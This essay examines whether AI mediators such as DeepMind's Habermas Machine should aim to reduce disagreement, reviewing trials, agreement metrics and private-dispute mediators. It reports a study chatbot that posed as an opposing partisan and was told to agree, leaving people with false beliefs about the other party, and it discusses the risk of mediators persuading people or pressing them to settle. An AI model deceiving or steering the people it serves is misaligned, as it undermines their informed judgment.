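# Should AI mediators aim to reduce disagreement among the people they serve?

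## What AI mediators do and what "less disagreement" can mean

An AI mediator is an AI system that drafts, summarises, questions or proposes on behalf of a whole group of people who disagree. Suppose five people in Britain are discussing whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16. Three are in favour and two are against. Each privately writes a short paragraph giving a view and the reasons for it. A language model uses the five paragraphs to draft a group statement, a text meant to express what the whole group can endorse. The model might write that young people have a stake in what governments decide, that schools should teach them how elections work before they first vote, and that members of this group differ on whether 16 is too early. The five criticise the draft, the model revises it, and four or all five endorse the result. Whether they disagree less than before depends on what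 counts as disagreement.

The example follows a procedure that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran with several thousand UK residents, mostly in groups of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. The voting age, one of the study's questions, is also in dispute in Parliament. A government bill would lower it to 16 for all UK elections, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026). The list of Lords amendments to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) includes one to keep the age at 18, one to make it 17 and one to require a referendum.

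### Deliberation, mediation and the jobs AI now does

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before a collective decision. In a citizens' assembly, which is a formal way of organising deliberation, a small but representative group of randomly chosen citizens discusses a controversial issue, often after hearing from experts. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies on national questions. Assemblies are expensive and slow, and only so many people can take part in one conversation. These limits are much of the reason for trying AI.

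Mediation starts with a dispute between parties. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a common view of the role, in which the mediator stays neutral and helps the parties reach a voluntary settlement without imposing one. An arbitrator decides the case. The American Arbitration Association's "AI Arbitrator", the subject of *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026), drafts awards in construction disputes, so it is not a mediator. The voting-age group involves both deliberation and mediation. Its members give reasons about a public question but talk only to the system, not to one another, an arrangement mediators call caucus mediation.

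Some AI systems draft joint texts for people who disagree, while others facilitate live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real charity money in a text chat facilitated by a language model. The facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) could summarise the discussion, prompt a member who had gone quiet, or argue for a neglected option when the group seemed to be settling too fast. Arguing for a neglected option works against agreement, at least for a while, so a single system can encourage agreement at some times and discourage it at others.

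Opinion-mapping tools such as Pol.is let large numbers of people vote on one another's short statements and then group the voters by their votes. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Pol.is, which shows how the disagreement is structured, with the Habermas Machine, which distils one consensus statement.

AI mediators also handle private disputes over deposits, refunds and rent, where hiring a human mediator can cost more than the claim is worth. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* describes Adri, an AI mediator that interviews each party separately and immediately proposes a non-binding settlement, which the parties vote to accept or reject. Human mediators can watch the case and step in. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) lists older systems that do related work: SAMA in India, which predicts outcomes and suggests resolutions; +Acordo in Brazil,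 which proposes settlements; and Rechtwijzer in the Netherlands, which looks for points of agreement in what the parties say they want.

### Five changes that go by the same name

"Less disagreement" can mean, among other things, that people jointly endorse a text or that their own positions move closer together, which is called convergence. One can easily happen without the other. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds, but in 66.6% of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Those figures total more than 125%, so in at least a quarter of cases a person who reported no change still preferred the group's text. Ratings from before and after the sessions do show some convergence on average. Tessler and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that people may endorse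 a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", without agreeing with everything in it. The wording can also help. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that a group statement can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which all five people in the voting-age group could sign without changing their positions.

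Conversely, the two opponents might soften from "strongly against" to "somewhat against" and still refuse any text that opens with "we support".

Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement with their positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans talked with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either shared or opposed their view on an issue they had picked. The chatbot was not a mediator, since it played one side and drafted nothing for a group, but the design separates feelings from positions. When the chatbot posed as a member of the other party who agreed with them, participants' gap in warmth between the two parties was 5.3 points smaller than when it posed as a like-minded member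 of their own party, against a starting average of 47.5. Their own positions did not measurably shift. After a month the difference in warmth was no longer detectable.

In the same experiment, the warmth gap also shrank, by 3.1 points, among people who talked with a member of their own party who disagreed with them, but mostly because they felt less warmly toward their own party. Hardly any of them liked their opponents more, so a drop in affective polarization doesn't necessarily mean that people have warmed to the other side.

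A calmer exchange can also end without a settlement. Hale and Gratch simulated disputes over a basketball jersey between human sellers and an AI buyer, with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. Sellers' messages expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI mediator stepped in than before. But 47% of those disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. Each condition had only 50 to 59 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether the AI mediator helped people settle.

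People can also come to understand the other side more accurately. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 500 American partisans to guess the other party's attitudes to green products. Democrats thought the average Republican was opposed, but the average Republican was moderately supportive. After participants spent ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party, their estimates were more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and their warmth toward the other side had risen by 4.3 points out of 100. Those whose beliefs changed most also warmed most. But accuracy and warmth don't always increase together. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the researchers instructed the opposing partisan to agree with the participant, and participants came away believing that the other party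 stood closer to them, though they had learned nothing about what its members really think. And a supporter of votes at 16 who learns that an opponent considers teenagers too ignorant to vote understands the opponent more accurately but may well like them less.

Finally, people can accept a decision that they opposed. Someone who loses the argument over the voting age may still think that 18 is right but treat the new electorate as legitimate. In the Lords, Lord Udny-Lister tabled one amendment to retain 18 and a separate one, about who should decide the age, to hold a referendum within two years of the Act. A voter who lost that referendum could accept the result without changing their mind about the age.

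### Facts, values and interests

The value of each of these changes depends partly on what the dispute is about. Some disputes concern facts. In a study by Córdova and colleagues, groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. One answer was correct by design, but each member had only part of the information. All three members chose the right person in 32.6% of groups without the AI facilitator and 56.5% of groups with it. A group can also agree unanimously on the wrong candidate, so less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean a better decision.

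The voting-age dispute also has a factual part. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for votes at 16, cites research from Austria, Scotland and Germany in its *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026). In that research, people who could first vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to keep voting into their twenties than those who started at 18. Evidence could confirm or overturn that finding, but it couldn't settle whether it is "right and fair", in the government's words, that people who will live longest with today's decisions should have a vote, or whether the voting age should match the age for standing for Parliament, as Lord Udny-Lister prefers. Those are disagreements over values, and two people with the same information can still disagree about them.

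Disputes over interests are different because the parties want conflicting things, whatever they believe. In the jersey quarrel, the buyer's instructions assigned 57 of 100 points to getting a refund. Sellers on average put 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the buyer's bad review removed. Exchanging a refund for a retracted review could leave both better off, and they wouldn't have to agree on who had misread the listing. Adri works on the same principle. Its founder told Mediation Magazine that it does no legal analysis and looks only for terms both parties could accept.

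Most political questions mix these kinds, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. Settling on 17 would be a natural bargain between people who want 16 and people who want 18. As an answer to the question of whether early voting builds a habit it makes no sense. (The peers who tabled 17 weren't offering a bargain, as it happens. Their stated purpose was to probe why the government had chosen 16.)

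### The group agreement index

To find out whether groups were less divided after using the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues needed a number. Before and after the sessions, each participant rated a position statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neutral" in the middle. The group agreement index is the gap between the numbers for and against, as a share of the group:

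index = 100 × |F − A| / N

F is the number of people who agree to any extent, A is the number who disagree to any extent, and N is the group size, including anyone neutral. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points, four to one scores 60, and unanimity scores 100. If one of the five is neutral, three to one scores 40 and two to two scores zero.

The index is easy to read, but it discards a lot of information. The table therefore also gives a finer measure, the average distance between two group members in steps on the seven-point scale. In every row except the first, all five people start at "somewhat" for or against.

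| What happens in a group of five | For–against | Index | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong supporters and two strong opponents all soften to "somewhat" | 3–2, then 3–2 | 20, then 20 | 3.6, then 1.2 |
| One lukewarm opponent becomes a lukewarm supporter | 3–2, then 4–1 | 20, then 60 | 1.2, then 0.8 |
| One lukewarm supporter becomes neutral | 3–2, then 2–2 | 20, then 0 | 1.2, then 1.2 |
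| All five become neutral | 3–2, then 0–0 | 20, then 0 | 1.2, then 0 |

In the first row, everyone compromises and the distance between them shrinks by two thirds, yet the score stays at 20. It would also stay at 20 if the change were reversed and five people with mild views came to hold strong ones. In the second row, one person moves two steps across the midpoint and the score triples. In the last row, five people hold exactly the same position, yet they get the lowest possible score.

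The formula also ignores which side has the majority, because it takes the absolute value of the gap. The Electoral Reform Society reports that two-thirds of Scottish adults opposed votes at 16 before the change and up to 60% supported it afterwards. If everyone took a side, the index for Scotland would have fallen from about 33 points to 20. On this measure Scots became more divided, when in fact a majority against had turned into a smaller majority in favour.

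The index still has some value, because its jumps even out when averaged over hundreds of groups. Tessler and colleagues also analysed ratings on the full scale. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise of about eight points in their main trials is equivalent to one such move for every five groups.

Parisi and colleagues measure agreement differently, by comparing how each member would divide the charity money. They use a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. This score changes when a member moves a charity's share from 70% to 60%, which a count of sides would miss. Their facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants still preferred having them. Because the two research programmes measure agreement differently, their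 results can't be compared directly. Neither measure covers dislike, how accurately people understand their opponents, or willingness to accept defeat.

People who build and study AI mediators disagree about which of these changes to aim for. Some think a mediator should help people agree, and can fairly be judged by how far they endorse a common text or move closer together. Others want it to protect disagreement by keeping rival positions and minority views visible, even when the group could agree on a shared statement. Still others think it should help people understand the issue and one another better, and leave it to them whether to agree.

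## How the Habermas Machine works and what its trials found

Much of the argument between these camps goes back to the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested in 2023. The project involved 5,734 UK residents, including about 2,500 whose answers helped train the system. Tessler and colleagues concluded that it helped people find common ground and left groups less divided. The evidence is much stronger for the first finding, which is about the text the system wrote, than for the second, which is about people's own positions.

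### One round, step by step

In a typical session, five people worked through three questions in about an hour. For the voting-age group, a round of some 15 minutes would go like this:

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, between 10 and 200 words long.
2. One language model, the generative model, turns the five opinions into sixteen candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each of the five people would rank the sixteen candidates, going by what that person wrote.
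4. A program treats the predicted rankings as ballots and works out which candidate would win. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four statements to show the group.
5. The five people rate the four statements for agreement and for quality, and rank them. The same voting rule picks a winner, this time from real ballots.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. An opponent of votes at 16 might object that the text treats the change as settled.
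7. The system drafts again, using the critiques along with the original opinions and the first winner, and the members rank the revised statements.
8. Each member says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they saw only drafts that had won a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences at this stage rather than collecting them directly. If it predicts someone's preferences wrongly, a draft that person would have liked can be eliminated before participants see it. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest showing participants their predicted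 rankings so that they can correct errors.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time and gives every member's ranking equal weight. A draft that would beat every other draft in a two-way vote always wins. The method also handles near-duplicates, which are likely when one model writes all sixteen drafts. If people voted only for their first choice, three almost identical drafts could take one vote each and lose to a draft that the other two members liked. The rule alone doesn't protect a minority, since three members who all rank a one-sided draft first will outvote the other two. Other rules for combining views would pick different winners.

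The Habermas Machine keeps the members apart, as caucus mediation does. In Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*, Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers, suggests that this lets people voice private beliefs without having to look clever or win the argument. But the members never see one another's reactions or get to know one another. The machine's exchange with each member is also more limited than a human mediator's. It takes in a paragraph and a critique, and it can't ask an opponent of votes at 16 whether 17 would be acceptable. Tessler and colleagues propose adding clarifying questions, among other additions.

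### Training for endorsement

DeepMind built both models from Chinchilla, its own language model from 2022. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and DeepMind trained it further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters and learned from participants' rankings. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, such as "this person put statement A above statement B", and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores:

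P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores that statements A and B get for one person. If the scores are equal, that person has a 50% chance of preferring A. The chance rises to 73% if a is one point higher than b, and to 88% if it is two points higher.

DeepMind trained the system to write statements that people would endorse. The reward model takes a member's written opinion as given and estimates which drafts that member would favour, so a draft scores well if the five people can already accept its wording. The training did not directly reward the system for changing minds, but it could have favoured persuasion indirectly, because the people who supplied the training data ranked the statements after reading them. If a statement won them over as they read, they would have ranked it higher, and the training would then have favoured statements like it.

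The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model not trained specifically for the task. Because Chinchilla is now several generations old, the trials are a better guide to how people respond to group statements than to how good such statements can be in 2026.

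### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. In every round, the other members saw one statement by that person and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons. (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives this figure as a share of participants, which is a different measure.) Using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and groups, Tessler and colleagues estimated the machine's share at 57.5%, plus or minus about four points. The machine's lead is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

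The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the human mediators' statements. People tend to favour longer texts, but participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The judges' ratings showed no clear difference in whether the statements fairly summed up the opinions, included the minority's view or were polarising. The paper's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but the detailed results support this only in that the judges thought the machine's statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

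The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. They had instructions, some training in writing group statements and the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred, worth up to about half their base pay. Neither side had a critique round, so the experiment compared first drafts on equal terms but left out responding to objections, which is a large part of what a skilled mediator does. The result shows that a 2022 language model with special training could write a slightly more acceptable paragraph than a motivated amateur, in seconds instead of minutes. Tessler and colleagues say that the main opportunity lies in speed, fairness and scale, and they put less weight on any "superhuman" skill.

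The dispute experiment by Hale and Gratch also used novice human mediators, so it doesn't show how AI compares with experienced ones. Its AI mediator suggested trade-offs significantly more often than the humans did, but the evidence that this led to better deals for both sides was only marginally significant.

### How far people moved

The evidence that groups became less divided comes mainly from three cohorts with 1,692 people in 349 groups. The group agreement index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts. In the first, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds, a move toward the group's opinion in 30.1%, and some other change in 4.6%. Participants gave their second ratings at the end of the session, so nobody knows how much of the movement lasted through the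 following week.

Reading other people's views might have been enough to produce this convergence, so Tessler and colleagues had another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rate one another's opinions without any group statement. Their index fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. This is probably the most useful comparison in the paper, because it makes it unlikely that the convergence came from rating the same question twice, writing down one's own opinion or learning what four other people think. But the comparison groups also wrote no critiques and voted on no drafts, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the mediated procedure made the difference.

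The critiques improved the text. In the three main cohorts, people chose the revised statement over the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised drafts came from a version of the system that never received them. Groups ranked the drafts higher when the system had used their critiques. This is good evidence that critiques make people more likely to endorse a statement, but it doesn't show whether they also bring people's positions closer together.

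### What happened to minorities

The researchers also measured how much each side's opinions counted in the finished statements. Using a language tool that converts text into a list of numbers, they placed every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position. For example, if the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1, a statement with a minority weight of 0.29 is at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and one with a minority weight of 0.36 is at 0.28, slightly closer to the middle.

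Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts. After the critiques the weight rose to 0.36, so the revised statements gave them somewhat more than their share. Summerfield described the system in the Taipei Times (2024) as broadly respecting the majority's view while trying not to leave the minority feeling "deeply disenfranchised". The measure is rough, because an opinion's place on the line accounts for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. A statement could also give the minority a weight of 0.36 by mentioning its position without any of the reasons for it.

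Although the revised text moved toward the minority, people's positions moved toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The imbalance is larger than these figures suggest, because a majority has more people to lose than to gain. In a group split three to two, the majority would shrink more often than it grew if everyone were equally likely to switch. The fact that majorities grew more often suggests that people in the minority were more likely to switch sides than people in the majority, although people who started out neutral may account for some of the growth. Minorities can therefore shrink even when a mediator writes balanced statements.

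Melanie Garson, a conflict-resolution specialist at University College London, raised a related worry in the same newspaper report: some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement, yet bear most of the consequences. Weighting views by how many people hold them does not help these minorities. If one person in a hundred used a wheelchair, a proportional statement on wheelchair access would give that person's view 1% of the weight.

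### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. DeepMind also tested the system on a more representative sample of 200 people, who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. It recruited them with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. They met online in small groups for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Agreement within the groups rose about as much as before. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could check whether opinions in separate groups moved in the same direction.

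| Position | Share agreeing before | Share agreeing after | Evidence of a real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was small enough to be chance. The marginal results also need some caution, because even if no views had really changed, nine tests at the usual threshold would have about a 37% chance of showing at least one apparent shift.

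People can move in the same direction without disagreeing less. On asylum, as with votes at 16 in Scotland, a minority position became a narrow majority. If everyone took a side, the index for the whole assembly would have fallen from 22 points to 2, even though the members of many small groups moved closer together. An organiser who wanted one clear answer on asylum from the 200 participants would have been further from it at the end.

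### What could have caused the convergence

Four of the five shifts in the table are toward positions British voters associate with the left, which could mean that the model had a slant and passed it on to participants. Tessler and colleagues tested for this. For each group, they counted how many of the statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's middle opinion, then checked whether groups that saw more such statements moved further toward agreeing. They found no significant relationship. A similar test in the main cohorts found no sign that people moved toward the majority because they saw more statements on the majority's side.

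These checks count against the simplest explanation, that people drift toward whichever side they see more often, but they don't establish what did move people. The estimate in the first test was slightly positive, with a margin of error that allows for anything from no effect to a moderate one. The tests also record only which side a statement falls on. A draft on prisons could fall exactly in the middle and still pair a vivid argument for releasing people with a dull one for keeping them in. And if the drafts made the same persuasive case to every group that discussed prisons, the test would find little difference between those groups. Tessler and colleagues write that the absence of a relationship implies that the content of the statements moved people toward the majority. That claim is stronger than the result supports, because ruling out one cause doesn't show which of the others was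 at work.

In the contest with human mediators, people's positions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human's statement won. This suggests that the caucus procedure causes the convergence, regardless of who writes the statement. That experiment had no critique round, so convergence may not depend on critiques either. But the analysis was exploratory and selected rounds by which statement won. Participants had also read a statement by the machine, so those rounds didn't test human mediation alone.

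Several explanations remain. A good synthesis may give people reasons they hadn't put together before. Comparing four drafts may make them think harder. Or people may go along with a text because it is presented as their group's view. Tessler and colleagues found that those who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved closer to where the others had started, and took this as a sign that a good statement allows people to shift. It could equally be that people who were already shifting liked the statement better. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which counts somewhat against the third explanation, although people can conform without feeling pushed. An experiment could separate these causes by showing the same paragraph to some people as their group's statement and to others as one stranger's opinion.

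The answer affects whether convergence is worth having. Someone who supports letting 16-year-olds vote and changes sides because of a better argument has gained something. It is much less clear that they gain anything if they change sides because the group seems to have decided.

### No experts and no conversation

Unlike members of ordinary citizens' assemblies, participants in the sessions heard no expert evidence and never talked to one another. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, objects to both omissions. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue together and are then asked for their views again. Fishkin also described a "trilemma" among democratic goals: counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible and having them think the issues through. On this analysis,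 the Habermas Machine does well on equality and may do well on inclusion, but it provides less of the deliberation that was supposed to make the result worthwhile.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledge in their 2026 follow-up that the original design set aside the quality of information and focused on combining opinions fairly. The system doesn't check facts. If all five people in the voting-age group believed that no country lets 16-year-olds vote, the group statement could repeat the mistake, and their unanimous endorsement wouldn't correct it. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding expert testimony or an AI assistant with vetted sources, but the trials tested neither.

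The value of direct conversation is more contested. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who deal only with a machine aren't deliberating at all. Sætra adds that the researchers never measured whether participants came to respect or trust one another, which is true of the main measures. Participants often reported in the surveys that they had learned about other viewpoints, but such reports are weaker evidence than a test of whether they could state an opponent's case. Garson objects on more practical grounds that when the parties have a continuing relationship, as neighbours or separated parents do, mediation may be partly about teaching them how to behave toward each other, and a jointly endorsed paragraph can't do that. This seems a smaller loss for 200 strangers advising a government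 on the minimum wage.

AI can support a group's conversation instead of replacing it. In a 2023 study co-authored by Fishkin, an automated moderator ran group discussions on Stanford's deliberative polling platform, and participants rated them about as highly as discussions with human moderators. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested the use of AI before people meet, assigning 1,173 Americans to 391 small groups. Some first talked with a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without pushing them in any direction. Their later discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality than those of groups that had done no reflection, and the gain over groups that had reflected unaided was nearly as large. The benefit was largest where members disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also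 reported more empathy toward dissenting peers, which is one of the things Sætra found missing from DeepMind's measurements.

The choice of questions also limits the findings. A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, leaving about 5,500. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this puts an AI system in charge of the political agenda. A more immediate problem for the results is that the screening may have removed some of the questions on which people are hardest to reconcile. Some hard questions remained, as the assembly discussed both Brexit and asylum, and the procedure changed nobody's view on Brexit.

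### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment. Researchers have reused its data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), for example, uses data from the virtual assembly, but a new analysis of the same 200 people can't show whether the effect would appear in others. The live-chat trials by Parisi and colleagues found no significant gain in consensus, but they tested a different kind of mediator on a different task, so they neither confirm nor refute the earlier result. They do suggest that adding a language model to a discussion isn't enough to bring people's views closer together.

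So far, only related systems have been used in the field. Waves, a €1 million trial that the British think tank Demos is running with two councils, asked people in the London borough of Camden about adult social care. More than 1,200 residents took part in the first phase, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. *Digital Democracy*, by Carl Miller, one of the project's directors, describes a four-stage process that ranks statements by how well they create common ground between opposing groups. Its purpose overlaps with the Habermas Machine's, but DeepMind tested only groups of up to five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that with much larger groups, a system that seeks the widest endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They propose a tiered process in which 1,000 residents would start at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would then look for agreement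 among the tables, ten at a time.

In Camden, also unlike in the trials, a council may act on what people say. DeepMind's participants had no stake in the outcome and little reason to misstate their views. In a real decision, someone who would accept a voting age of 17 might write that any change from 18 is unacceptable, hoping to move the statement closer to that position. The Habermas Machine treats every opinion as sincere, and Tessler and colleagues say the effects of such tactics on a system this complex are hard to predict.

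## The case for helping people agree

If Parliament can't settle on a new voting age, the age stays at 18. Opponents of votes at 16 then get what they wanted and supporters get nothing, so leaving a dispute open isn't neutral between the two sides. People who think AI mediators should aim for agreement point out that a group ends up with some outcome whether or not its members agree on one, and that the delay often harms them as well.

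### What it costs to stay divided

Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 follow-up with an example from medicine. In the early 2000s, critics in the United States asked whether the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to older people and some demographic groups, and whether it took account of how urgently patients needed a transplant. Experts, patients and advocates took 20 years to work out a replacement that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups both praised it. Surgeons couldn't stop transplanting kidneys during those 20 years, so patients kept receiving them under the disputed rules. If a mediator had brought the same people to the same agreement in five years, patients would have had the better system 15 years earlier.

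In their original paper, Tessler and colleagues call agreement "a prerequisite for people to act collectively". That is too strong, since a council can act on a three-to-two vote and the losers will usually go along with it. Agreement matters more when nobody has the authority to impose a decision, or when a decision will only work if the people who opposed it cooperate. Neighbours who share a drive and countries negotiating a treaty are both in that position. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, an article on conflict and cooperation in argument, describes a similar motive behind theories that make consensus the goal of arguing. People who have to cooperate need to bring their beliefs and intentions into line, and exchanging reasons seems a good way to do it. This assumes that good reasons tend to win, and if they don't, a group can coordinate successfully on a mistake.

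### A bargain that changes nobody's mind

People can strike a bargain without giving up any of their beliefs. Suppose a tenant is about to move out of a flat. The landlord wants to keep £300 of the deposit for a stained carpet, and also wants the flat back two weeks early because a new tenant is waiting. The tenant says the stain was always there and would rather stay until the end of the month. Each divides 100 points between the two issues to show how much each one matters to them. The tenant puts 70 on the money and 30 on the two weeks, and the landlord does the reverse.

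| Outcome | Tenant's points | Landlord's points |
|---|---|---|
| No settlement: the landlord keeps the £300 and the tenant stays | 30 | 30 |
| They split both issues: £150 each, and the tenant leaves one week early | 50 | 50 |
| They trade: the landlord returns the £300 and the tenant leaves two weeks early | 70 | 70 |

Meeting in the middle on everything is better for both than no settlement, but the trade is better still, because each concedes the issue they care less about and gets their way on the other. Each is better off by their own reckoning, whether or not the tenant's 70 points are worth as much as the landlord's. They can also keep disagreeing about the carpet. Neither wants to be the first to admit that one of the issues matters less to them, but a mediator who hears from both in private can see the trade and propose it.

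The trade doesn't always benefit both sides. In the jersey disputes that Hale and Gratch staged, exchanging a full refund for a retracted review would leave the average seller nine points worse off, because refusing the refund was worth 39 points and removing the review only 30. Both sides would gain from a partial refund, though. If half a refund earns each side half the points, the seller goes from 39 to about 50 and the buyer from 14 to about 29. But the agreement may hurt other shoppers, who no longer see a review that might have warned them.

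### How AI mediators did in private disputes

The same experiment tested whether an AI mediator helps people find such trades. The 164 human sellers argued by text with a buyer played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away. Sellers earned a bonus of up to $3 based on how much they got of what they had said they wanted, and no bonus if the dispute ended without a deal. The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each message, a small, fast one rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and if the score was above seven, a larger one wrote a message. Both the AI and the human mediators could see how each party had divided their 100 points.

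Hale and Gratch calculated the room for trade in each dispute, which they call its integrative potential, from the two lists of points:

integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

The vectors b and s are the buyer's and seller's points, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The result ranges from 0, when both parties weight the issues identically, to 1, when each cares only about issues that don't matter to the other. The tenant and the landlord would score about 0.28. A seller with the average weights would score about 0.08 against this buyer, so many of the disputes probably offered less to trade than the deposit example does.

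The AI mediators suggested a trade at 38% of their opportunities to step in, and the human mediators at 7%. For example, one human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise, while one AI mediator set out two complete packages, one of which was a return for a full refund, with the buyer paying the postage and both sides posting neutral updates. The more room there was for trade, the better sellers did with an AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04). The same pattern in the two parties' combined scores just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Because a walk-away counted as zero for both parties, these scores don't show whether the AI helped people find better deals or only helped more of them reach one. The difference in walk-aways was not statistically significant.

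The finding that sellers calmed down also calls for caution. A language model scored the emotion in each message, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well on anger but hardly at all on fear or sadness. And both kinds of mediator had the advantage of an honest list of what the parties would give up, which few people in a real dispute would hand over.

Onlookers seem to rate AI mediators more highly than the results so far justify. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 106 people compared interventions in recorded disputes over a jersey, one by a language model and one by a novice human, and judged the model's more effective by 71 to 35. But the recorded parties couldn't respond to the interventions, so the test measured only whether the advice looked good. The researchers then ran 98 live disputes with human mediators and found that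 the parties did better when the mediator behaved more as a language model would have. That is encouraging, although it doesn't show that a model in the mediator's place would have done as well.

### People who ask for a settlement

Most people who take a private dispute to a mediator want it to end. If a tenant and a landlord choose mediation over going to court, they are asking for help finding terms. A mediator that saw a trade that could settle the dispute but didn't mention it, so that the two could explore their differences more fully, would put someone else's idea of a good conversation ahead of what they asked for. This argument assumes only that adults may decide what they want out of their own disputes, not that agreement is valuable in general.

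This argument also covers only people who chose mediation. An online marketplace might send every complaint to its own AI mediator, whether or not the customer wants to bargain. The participants in DeepMind's trials had joined a study and hadn't asked anyone to reconcile them. Tessler and colleagues say that everyone involved would have to agree beforehand to a more ambitious use of AI, drafting texts in negotiations between several parties or countries.

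People who want a settlement may still not want the one on offer, and a party in no position to refuse it consents only in a weak sense. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties settled, which gave them a reason to make refusing difficult. A company that judges its AI mediator by how many cases settle has a similar reason.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

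*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project during the war in Gaza with people who needed to act together and wanted to agree. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, between April and July 2024. Peacebuilders who were Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues and then a joint one with about 120 people.

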